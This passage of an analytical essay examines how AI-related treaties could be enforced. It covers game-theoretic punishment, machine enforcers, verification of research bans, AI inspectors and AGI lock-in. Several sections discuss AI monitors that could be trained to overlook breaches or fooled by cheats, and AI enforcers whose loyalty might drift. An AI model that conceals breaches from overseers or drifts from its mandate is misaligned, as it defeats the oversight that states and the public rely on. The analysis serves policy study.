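|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Victim | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Cheating gains the violator 1 now and costs it 3 in the next round, so it doesn't pay if

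3δ ≥ 1,

or δ is at least 1/3. The violator could also resist the punishment by arming, which would give it 1 instead of 0. But the punishment would then start again, costing it another 3 a round later, so the same condition makes it submit.

A, the victim, gets 4 from punishing and only 3 from forgiving, so B can no longer persuade A to forgive. With δ at 0.9, A's average payoff from the start of the punishment is 3.1 and B's is 2.7, compared with 3 each if A forgives.

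Eric van Damme proved that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives renegotiation, at exactly the same discount factors as when the players cannot renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledged his proof in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, along with their own claim to the contrary in an early draft. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof for games in general and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The faulty step concerned outcomes that no single pair of moves produces, as Günther (2017) explained in a draft of the note. Mutual compliance is a single pair of moves, so the mistake doesn't affect the solution above.

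Other games may have no suitable punishment. An agreement survives renegotiation only if each player would face a punishment that leaves it worse off than the agreement did, even if it resists, and leaves the victim at least as well off. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms agree to keep prices high, although either could take the whole market by charging slightly less. Their agreement meets this condition only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of the profits. Renegotiation therefore rules out very unequal agreements between these firms, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, sufficiently patient states could still sustain the tribute that lets A arm in every second round.

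The one-sided punishment would also be hard for a real state to accept. When the Soviet Union took down its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, it only returned to compliance. Under this scheme it would also have had to keep to the treaty while the United States built something the treaty banned. A state won't agree to that if one round of unarmed compliance could make it lose the next war. The penalty would have to benefit the victim without endangering the violator, which suggests using money, or perhaps access to computing power, rather than weapons.

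Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, think that punishments that hurt both sides may be more robust than this theory suggests. One state has to propose forgiveness, and the two can treat the proposal as a new offence. Suppose both states are due to arm for one more round, and B offers to skip it. If A accepts, each gets 3. If A refuses, their custom requires B to comply in that round while A arms, so A gets 4 and B gets 0. A will therefore refuse, so B does better to say nothing and get 1 while both arm. Safronov and Strulovici compare rewarding A for refusing to rewarding someone who exposes a bribe. This works only if both sides know the custom and expect each other to follow it, which seems a lot to hope for in a first treaty between rivals.

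### Why it is harder with many countries

When many countries benefit from the same agreement, punishing one violator can hurt all the others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that renegotiation-proof treaties on shared resources could achieve little when they had many members.

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) shows why with a simpler model. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 4 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If two countries both cut, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If one cheats, it must then cut alone for a round while the other pollutes. The victim gets 3 from this punishment, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving, so it is willing to punish. If three countries all cut, each gets 9 − 4 = 5. If one cheats, the two victims would get only 3 each by polluting while the violator cuts alone.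 They would rather forgive, so the threat of punishment already fails with three countries.

If cutting costs c and brings each country b, the largest number that can sustain full cooperation this way is

1 + c/b,

rounded down. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, as many as 150 countries can do it, but each of them gains only 1. With the first set of numbers, 150 countries would gain 446 each if they all cut pollution, and the treaty would collapse. Barrett concludes that the countries of the world can sustain a treaty like this only when they don't have much to gain from it.

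The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) drew similar conclusions in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*. Its example of success is a treaty on North Pacific fur seals with just four members. In one FAO simulation of rich countries paying poorer ones to conserve wildlife, at most three donors could fully cooperate when the gain was about 182, compared with 71 when it was 0.02.

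Barrett also considered what would happen if every country always kept the treaties it signed, which is what the designers of treaty-following AI hope to achieve. With five countries and the original costs and benefits, only two sign. They get 2 each, while the three outsiders bear no costs and get 6 each. A third country would get only 5 if it joined, so it stays out. Perfect compliance therefore does nothing about states that decline to join. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addressed this problem by restricting trade with outsiders. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such measure.

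Barrett's limit depends on all the innocent countries punishing the violator. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) describes several schemes that don't require this. In one, only countries in the violator's region punish it, which can more than double participation in the agreement in a world of two regions. Another limits the number of countries that punish.

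With Barrett's first set of numbers, one punisher is enough. Suppose five countries are cutting pollution and getting 11 each. After a breach, one victim pollutes for a round while everyone else cuts, including the violator. The punisher gets 12, so it won't want to forgive. The violator gets 8. It gained 1 by cheating and loses 3 when punished, so the treaty holds if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for two states. The same calculation works for 150 countries. Asheim and Holtsmark (2008) proved a more general result, later published as *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009). In their model, if countries are patient enough, an efficient climate treaty can always pass Farrell and Maskin's weak test, so countries don't have to choose between a treaty with many members and one that achieves a lot.

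This is a good reply to Barrett's mathematics, but it has a weakness. In the example with five countries, the three bystanders also lose 3 each while the punishment lasts, and the punisher gains only 1, so the bystanders could easily pay the punisher to forgive. The scheme works only if they can't make such payments, or if the group punishes countries that do.

### Giving the job to a machine

Optimists about AI would avoid these difficulties by having a machine impose the penalty. Then it wouldn't matter whether A and B wanted to forgive a breach, because neither would make the decision. But this works only if they can't stop the machine.

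If two states can jointly switch off a machine that punishes treaty violations, they will do so whenever the penalty hurts them both. Removing that option makes the threat believable, but the machine will then carry out mistaken punishments as reliably as deserved ones.

Even a very accurate system can make many mistakes if it runs often enough. With 10,000 checks a year and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly punish someone ten times a year. If there were also two real breaches and it caught both, ten of its twelve punishments would be wrong.

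Suppose these ten mistakes fall equally on the two states. If cheating gains a state 1 and the machine catches 80 percent of breaches, the penalty must be at least 1.25 to deter cheating. Each state then loses 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 a year to wrongful penalties. Since each gets 3 a year under the treaty before penalties and 1 in an arms race, both would be better off with the arms race. A second check that wrongly confirmed 1 percent of false alarms would reduce the mistakes to one every ten years, provided the two checks didn't tend to fail together.

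It would also help if the punished state paid the penalty to the other state. Wrongful payments would then roughly cancel out over time. The victim of a real breach would also lose money by forgiving it, so the joint off-switch would no longer undermine the threat of punishment. But each state would profit from false alarms about its rival and might try to cause them.

States could hand over money in advance so that a violator is sure to pay. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies games with a known last round, in which the prospect of recovering a deposit at the end can keep players cooperating when they no longer have to fear retaliation. The basic scheme still relies on everyone ceasing to cooperate after a breach, which hurts the innocent too. The paper finds that milder punishments require larger deposits. Suppose eight countries can each put 1 into a fund that quadruples in value and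 is then shared equally. If all contribute, each gains 4 − 1 = 3 a round. If one cheats and the rest then stop contributing, the cheat gets nothing. But if six of the other seven carry on, the cheat gets 4 × 6/8 = 3 a round without contributing. That is as much as it gained by cooperating, so only the deposit can deter it. Great powers would also have to find someone none of them could intimidate to hold the money.

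### The DAO

In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into a fund called The DAO. A program on Ethereum's shared public ledger ran the fund, and the fund's terms gave the code priority over any explanation in ordinary language. The program ran exactly as written, but a flaw in the code made it possible to withdraw money repeatedly before the program updated the user's balance. On 17 June someone used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund.

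The fund's rules also locked the money in the offshoot for several weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a change to the ledger that would return the ether to the investors, and most of the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority refused, arguing that nobody could rely on contracts that the majority might rewrite. They kept running the original ledger as Ethereum Classic.

The investors got their money back only because the commitment was weaker than it had looked. People also learned that enough Ethereum users acting together could overrule a contract, but doing so took weeks of argument and split the network, so nobody could count on it happening again. The delay is probably the most useful detail for treaty designers, because it gave people time to correct a mistake without giving any one person the power to cancel a transaction.

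States could not copy the rest of the solution so easily. People who disagreed about the theft could each use the version of the ledger they preferred, but two rival powers can't follow different versions of the same treaty. Ethereum also had only ledger entries to restore, but a vote can't bring back a data centre that a machine has wrongly destroyed.

### Perimeter

A country that has suffered a devastating nuclear attack gains little by destroying the attacker, so an enemy might doubt that it would retaliate. There might also be nobody left to give the order. In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which it had built to make sure the country could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

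The journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic system, but the one they built left the last step to people. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the missiles below. Much of this comes from the recollections of people who worked on Soviet nuclear command, and it isn't clear how much freedom the officers had to refuse. Russian commanders have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have published little about how it works.

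The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a commitment device, because a threat can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, explained that it was also a safeguard against hasty decisions by the Soviet leaders themselves. If they knew that retaliation was assured, they would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. One such warning came in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

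Perimeter therefore suggests that even a state with an unusually strong interest in guaranteed punishment didn't want to leave the final decision to a machine. A government today might trust modern AI more than the Soviets trusted the computers of the early 1980s. Better AI makes an error less likely, but a mistaken nuclear launch would still do just as much damage.

### Planning for what the treaty does not foresee

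A false alarm is a mistake about the facts, but a machine can also get the facts right and apply a rule to a situation that its drafters never imagined. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance, and all treaties are incomplete in this sense.

A fixed trigger can still work well when it depends on one simple fact that everyone can see. In 1936, after Japan had given notice that it was leaving the Washington naval treaty, Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any Washington power had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the higher limit applied without further negotiation. The Americans fitted 16-inch guns to their new ships, while Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and had to use them.

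For less predictable events, a treaty can include an escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation for a while without leaving the treaty. Trade agreements have long allowed governments to restrict imports temporarily when a surge threatens a domestic industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argued that governments facing unpredictable pressure at home do better with such a clause, provided that using it carries a penalty. The penalty must be large enough to stop them from using the clause all the time, but small enough that they don't break the agreement instead.

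In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each state has a 10 percent chance every year of an emergency, such as a threat from a third country, that raises its gain from arming from 1 to 5. With δ at 0.7, permanent retaliation would cost it

2 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 4.7

in all. It therefore complies in ordinary years but breaks the treaty in an emergency, and there is a 19 percent chance each year that at least one of the states will have one. Now suppose that either state may arm for a year if it pays the other 3. Paying 3 to gain 1 makes no sense in an ordinary year. In an emergency it is worth paying, and the other state gets back exactly what it loses by complying alone. The treaty survives, and nobody has to judge whether the emergency was real.

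Arms treaties more often contain a withdrawal clause, which usually lets a party leave after giving notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way. An escape clause would keep the rest of the treaty in force, but it would be reckless where breakout is possible, because the victim might be unable to collect the payment afterwards.

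AI might offer an alternative to both the fixed trigger and the fee. A machine able to interpret rules could ask why a data centre had exceeded its limit, check the answer against other evidence, and decide whether the treaty's authors would have wanted a penalty. (AI agents that interpret treaties for their own governments would do similar work without being neutral.)

Suppose an AI judge reviews each alarm from the earlier system that makes ten mistakes a year. It excuses 95 percent of the false alarms but also 20 percent of the real breaches. The chance of punishing a breach falls from 80 to 64 percent, so the penalty has to rise from 1.25 to about 1.56. But each state now suffers a wrongful penalty only once every four years, so its yearly loss falls from 6.25 to about 0.39 and the treaty is worth having again.

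Cheats would try to make their breaches look like accidents. If the judge therefore excused 95 percent of real breaches too, only 4 percent of breaches would lead to punishment. The penalty would have to be 25, and each state would lose 6.25 a year to mistakes, the same as with the fixed trigger. An AI judge is useful only to the extent that it can tell guilty states from innocent ones when the guilty are trying to fool it. It is also much harder to inspect than a fixed rule, so each state would have to worry that the other had influenced it.

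A treaty could have a simple trigger immediately impose a mild, reversible penalty, such as pausing the suspect computers, and give a judge (human or AI) a few weeks to decide on any harsher penalty. The pause would have to be long enough to investigate and strict enough to prevent the violator from finishing what it had started.

AI might also help states write more complete treaties, by anticipating more situations and checking more kinds of behaviour, but those treaties could end up with fewer members. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, study climate treaties between countries that both pollute and invest in green technology. If a treaty can cover investments as well as pollution, most countries prefer to stay out and benefit from the efforts of others. If it can't cover investments, a country that invests a lot weakens its position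 in the next negotiation, because the others can then ask it to make deeper cuts. Long agreements postpone that negotiation, and Battaglini and Harstad find that only large groups commit to them. A country that stays out may therefore leave the rest with a short, weak agreement, which gives it a reason to join. If AI let inspectors verify every investment, treaties could cover investments too, and that reason would disappear.

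## How many people and activities would have to be watched?

The more activities a treaty covers, the more its inspectors have to watch. Whether strict enforcement must lead to surveillance of everyone depends on how many people could break the treaty, how well they could hide it and how much harm a breach would do.

### What determines the reach

Suppose N people or organisations could commit a breach, and each has a probability a of trying in a given year. If the world can live with T successful breaches a year, inspectors must stop at least this share of the attempts:

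1 − T/(N × a).

A ban on very large computing clusters might apply to 50 organisations. If each has a 2 percent chance of trying to break it in a given year, there is one attempt a year on average, and stopping 90 percent of attempts keeps successes to one a decade. A ban on certain AI research might apply to 20,000 people. Even if only one in a thousand tries to break it each year, that makes 20 attempts, and inspectors would have to stop 99.5 percent of them to keep successes that rare.

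The harm from each breach matters just as much. One forbidden experiment is probably much less dangerous than one forbidden superintelligence. If the world could tolerate five secret experiments a year, inspectors would have to stop only 75 percent of attempts. With Bostrom's home-made bomb, N is nearly everyone and T is close to zero, so almost nothing short of total surveillance would work.

Some breaches are also much easier to find than others. Inspectors could catch most large clusters with satellite images, electricity records and site visits. To catch most experiments run on equipment that fits in a cupboard, they might have to search offices or read people's messages. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn the aims of AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims", such as that a building holds 5,000 chips. A claim that nobody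 in the building is doing forbidden research is much harder to check, because inspectors have to judge what each person is working on.

### A ban on research

A limit on computing power would not stop AI progress by itself, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms and data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could also check compliance with a ban on research, starting from a draft treaty written with colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

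Scher leaves open exactly which research to ban. The draft treaty mainly targets work likely to make the most advanced AI more capable, and possibly the design of better AI chips. It might also be worth banning research that would undermine inspection, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites.

Much of this work needs little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Few households own that much, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers are also hard to count. Estimates range from thousands, if they include only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if they include every software engineer. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable.

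The paper lists 28 measures, and they differ greatly in whom they affect. These are some of the main ones:

| Measure | Whom it affects | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Staff at AI companies | Code, experiment logs and research documents |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Staff at AI companies and other high-risk researchers | What they do at work |
| Interviews and employment tracking | People who have worked in or near banned fields | Their answers and their jobs |
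| Intelligence gathering | Suspects and people close to them | Communications, hiring and chip rentals |
| Monitoring of AI use | Everyone who uses a model capable of banned research | Their requests and the model's answers |

Tracking people's jobs has a loose precedent. An international centre set up in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills.

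Monitoring AI use comes closest to mass surveillance. A treaty aimed at perhaps 20,000 researchers could lead to an AI reading what millions of other people type, because any of them might be asking a capable model to do forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen requests for other kinds of misuse, so screening for this research too would be easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Governments could instead restrict chips to models that cannot do the research, which would leave conversations private. But Scher says current ways of removing an ability from a model, or checking that it is gone, are not robust.

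Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowing intrudes on few people, and a government could offer rewards, or asylum for the whistleblower's family. Criminal penalties would also deter many researchers. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

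Inspectors could also look for secret research at the point where it is put to use. Someone who develops a better algorithm on a few hidden chips may still need a large cluster to train a powerful model with it. If inspectors review the code for all large training runs, they can look for unpublished methods. They would miss many secret experiments but still stop people from using the results on the largest clusters. This works only while training a dangerous model requires a large cluster.

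AI systems that can do research would change whom inspectors need to watch. People object less to constant monitoring of machines than of people, but anyone with the right model and some hidden chips could run as many AI researchers as the chips allowed. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because once AI can do the research, a secret project needs no human experts who might reveal it.

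Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspections could expose secrets. Well-meaning officials could also apply a ban badly and stop work it was never meant to cover.

### Why the perimeter can widen

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The estimates are very uncertain, and different assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten. A treaty that limits computing power must therefore keep lowering its limit to block models of the same ability.

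Suppose that a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips running for several months. If the fall in computing needs continued at a steady rate, the required cluster would shrink below the 10,000 or so chips that satellites can reliably spot, and then to eight, after this many years:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Below 10,000 chips | Down to 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 8.6 |
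| 10-fold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million advanced chips to remain untraced. These would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips, or 125,000 clusters of eight.

The lowest rate in the table comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A ban that covered new algorithms but not better data would therefore have missed most of the gain, at least for small models. Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models.

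The last column is the least certain, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a method that saves 10 percent on a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Gains like these cut the number of chips a dangerous model needs from 100,000 to 30,000 more easily than from 80 to 24.

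A ban on research would also slow the decline in computing needs. If those needs are falling threefold a year and the ban slows progress to a tenth of its former pace, the required cluster would take 21 years to shrink below 10,000 chips instead of two. Governments could therefore put off a search for small clusters by watching researchers now.

There are signs that AI progress sped up in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki reported how well 13 OpenAI models, before any later training, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss (the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR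 puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Loss falls when a company uses better methods or more computing power, so the chart does not show how quickly a treaty's limit would have to fall. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then scaled it up while also applying two years of accumulated research. If so, part of the drop was a one-time catch-up. But a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

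Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss data also leave out later reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Techkoll reports that two such indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To set a limit, governments would need to know, for each year, how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, including every stage of training.

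### Inspectors that report only breaches

For AI companies, Scher favours automated review, in which an AI reads everything and alerts people only when it finds a possible breach. For example, it might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing the program. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests inspectors could use either outside AIs they trust or the company's own AI agents. The company's agents would be cheaper to set up, but the company could have trained them to overlook breaches.

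Even short reports can reveal a lot if inspectors can request enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). An official who could choose the questions might work out the size of a company's next training run by asking whether it was above one figure, then another. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions and limit how often inspectors can ask them. False alarms would reveal more. If people sent a billion requests a day to monitored models and the monitoring AI wrongly flagged one in a million, human reviewers would read 1,000 innocent requests a day.

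A treaty could require both states to approve any change to the inspector's instructions, and attestation could help confirm that the approved version is running. This would protect each state from the other, but the two governments could still agree to use the inspector against people, for example by adding a question to find their critics. A court with the power to reject new questions would help if it were independent. Publishing the questions would also help, although cheats could learn from them what to avoid.

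If the inspector deletes the data as soon as it has answered its question, nobody can use the data later to answer other questions. But then nobody can investigate a breach the inspector missed, and a wrongly accused company may be unable to clear its name. The company could keep the originals while the inspectors keep only hashes, as in the design for network taps, but a later government could then demand the originals.

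Auditors could test the inspector by planting breaches, along with harmless code that looks suspicious, and checking which it reports. They could also log every question, but the log would restrain the two governments only if someone outside them could read it.

METR has already carried out an inspection with limits on what it could publish. Anthropic gave it internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An inspector can therefore publish a judgement while keeping secrets, but everyone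 else then has to trust that judgement, which a rival state would find harder than METR's readers do.

Apple tried to solve a similar problem in 2021, when it planned to check photos uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known images of child abuse. Apple would have learned nothing about an account's photos until about 30 of them matched, and every image on the list had to come from at least two child-protection organisations under different governments. Security researchers objected that the same system could look for anything, so a government might press Apple to add political images. Apple promised to refuse, but dropped the plan in 2022. An Apple executive later said that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

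### Do the uses of monitoring expand?

In 2020, ministers in Singapore said that the country's Covid app, TraceTogether, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents had joined the scheme, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. A law on police powers had allowed this all along. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

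In 2006, a United States court that met in secret broadened the meaning of a law without any change to its wording. The law let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court accepted that this covered the records of nearly all domestic phone calls. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

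These cases are famous because the uses expanded, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. For a fair estimate, we would need a list of monitoring programmes drawn up when they began, and a count of how many later gained new uses. But the two cases do suggest safeguards. A treaty could require its limits to override domestic police laws, which would have closed the gap in Singapore. It could also require every ruling on what inspectors may ask to be published, so that nobody could secretly broaden the meaning of a word like "relevant".

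Monitoring can also expand while its purpose stays the same. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the IAEA's members drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors access to more places and more information. The inspectors were still looking for nuclear weapons work, and each state could decide whether to accept the new terms. A treaty on computing power would need similar extensions as dangerous models became cheaper to train. Some states with much less to hide than Iraq would then be asked to open many more small computers to inspection.

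## Would such an order be permanent?

If states can extend an inspector's powers long after signing a treaty, it matters how long the treaty and its enforcer will last. Human institutions have always eventually changed or collapsed, which has given people a way out of bad ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could remove this way out. They think it would be technically possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

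Lock-in means that some feature of the world is very likely to last for an extremely long time. The feature could be a ban on a weapon, a democratic constitution or the wishes of a dictator.

### Why an AI-run order might last

An institution first has to remember its purpose. Written laws leave gaps, which later readers fill in their own way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole AI mind that could judge new cases as the founders intended. In a forum discussion of *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden estimated how much storage this would take. If each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a single bit has only a 0.4 percent chance of staying unchanged for a billion years. But if a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them each day to the majority value, a petabyte of data (8 quadrillion bits) has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact. Keeping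 all five copies in each of five places around the world would protect the data from accidents and bring the total to 25 petabytes. The estimate depends on errors being independent and on someone continuing to replace worn-out machines.

The AIs that do the institution's work must also keep pursuing the stored goal, even though learning about the world may change their goals. The institution could reset them often, let copies that have learned less check those that have learned more, and settle doubtful cases by majority vote. For the hardest cases, it could restart the original mind. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

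Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. AIs would do all its essential work, so no strike or mutiny could bring it down, and it could watch anyone who might build a rival. MacAskill says two countries could also bind themselves indefinitely by treaty, without a world government. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which nobody can do today.

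Finnveden and colleagues explain why the fall of past regimes may be a poor guide:

| Source of instability | Past example | Why AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Egypt returned to its old gods after the pharaoh Akhenaten died | AIs need not age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing |
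| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Inventors may eventually run out of major discoveries, or the institution may stop them |
| Rebellion | Soldiers and officials turn against their rulers | Loyal AIs could replace them |
| Natural disasters | Asteroids and supervolcanoes darken the sky | AIs could run on nuclear power and keep copies everywhere |

It isn't clear how much each source has mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

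Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain that AIs would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by halting all progress. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

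These are claims about what is feasible, not predictions that anyone will build such an institution or that it will be possible as soon as AGI arrives. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create one they couldn't change later.

### What a million years requires

If an order has a probability h of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. For an even chance of lasting a million years,

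h ≈ ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007,

or about 7 in 10 million. That has to cover war, rebellion, software faults and everything else together. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. At that rate, natural disasters alone would leave an order only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. The institution would have to be much hardier than people are now.

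Past states came nowhere near this. A state with an even chance of lasting 200 years has a yearly risk of ending of about 0.35 percent, 5,000 times too high. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examined how long pre-modern states survived. It covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk of a state ending rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off, and a few states lasted for millennia.

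It would also be very hard to show that a new order was safe enough. After a century without a collapse, observers could rule out only yearly risks above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Any belief that an order would last a million years must therefore rest mostly on reasoning about its design.

The yearly risk need not stay constant, however. MacAskill imagines rulers who are secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the rulers have a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage. They would pass a million years after 17 stages, with a probability of

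0.95¹⁷ ≈ 42 percent.

If the risk of failure in every decade were the same as in the first, they would have only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk instead halved at each stage, they would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. No dynasty has managed this, but none has had rulers or officials who could live indefinitely.

An order can outlast everyone who signed it even if it falls far short of a million years. If its risk of collapse is about 0.7 percent a year, it has an even chance of surviving a century.

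### Reasons to doubt it

Hanson thinks large systems tend to decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points out that software becomes harder to change with age, because haphazard changes make its parts depend more on one another. Programmers can tidy it up for a while, but they almost always replace it in the end. Legal systems, firms and empires seem to decay too, and he thinks global government might as well.

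The decay Hanson describes comes largely from repeated changes, so an enforcer that kept returning to its original state could avoid much of it. But it would then have trouble keeping up with a changing world, unless it stopped the world from changing. A treaty with a narrow purpose might avoid this problem more easily than a world government, and Hanson asks whether keeping the system simple and modular would be enough. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he later admitted that he had missed "the most worrisome scenario", a world government that works well but has bad values.

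Hanson also doubts that immortal AIs would keep the same values. He notes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that an AI, unlike a nation, can be restored from a backup. But resets and majority votes protect mainly against random drift. Like AI inspectors with the same blind spots, copies that share a flaw in their reasoning could all accept the same bad argument.

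A participant in the forum discussion raised this problem and asked how anyone could build a filter to block every argument that exploits such a flaw. Finnveden replied that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative" and let none of its AIs do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. The participant objected that new technology often raises philosophical questions, and that lock-in would hardly be worth having if it wasted 99 percent of the future's value. A treaty enforcer, for example, might have to decide whether a new kind of software counts as a weapon.

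Restarting the original mind would help with surprises only up to a point. If the diplomats who banned germ warfare in 1925 had stored a judge to interpret their treaty, it would have to learn a century of biology before ruling on an engineered virus, and its judgement might depend on who taught it and in what order. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies differently and letting them compare their conclusions. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option, if one were available. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, because centralised power might let a single hack cause trouble everywhere.

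Rivals may be the most persistent source of change. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, disasters and disorder, but that governments might still be able to attack one another. That threat could end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. Otherwise, competition might continue and favour the most aggressive and hardest-working societies, which would make the future partly predictable, though not because of any treaty.

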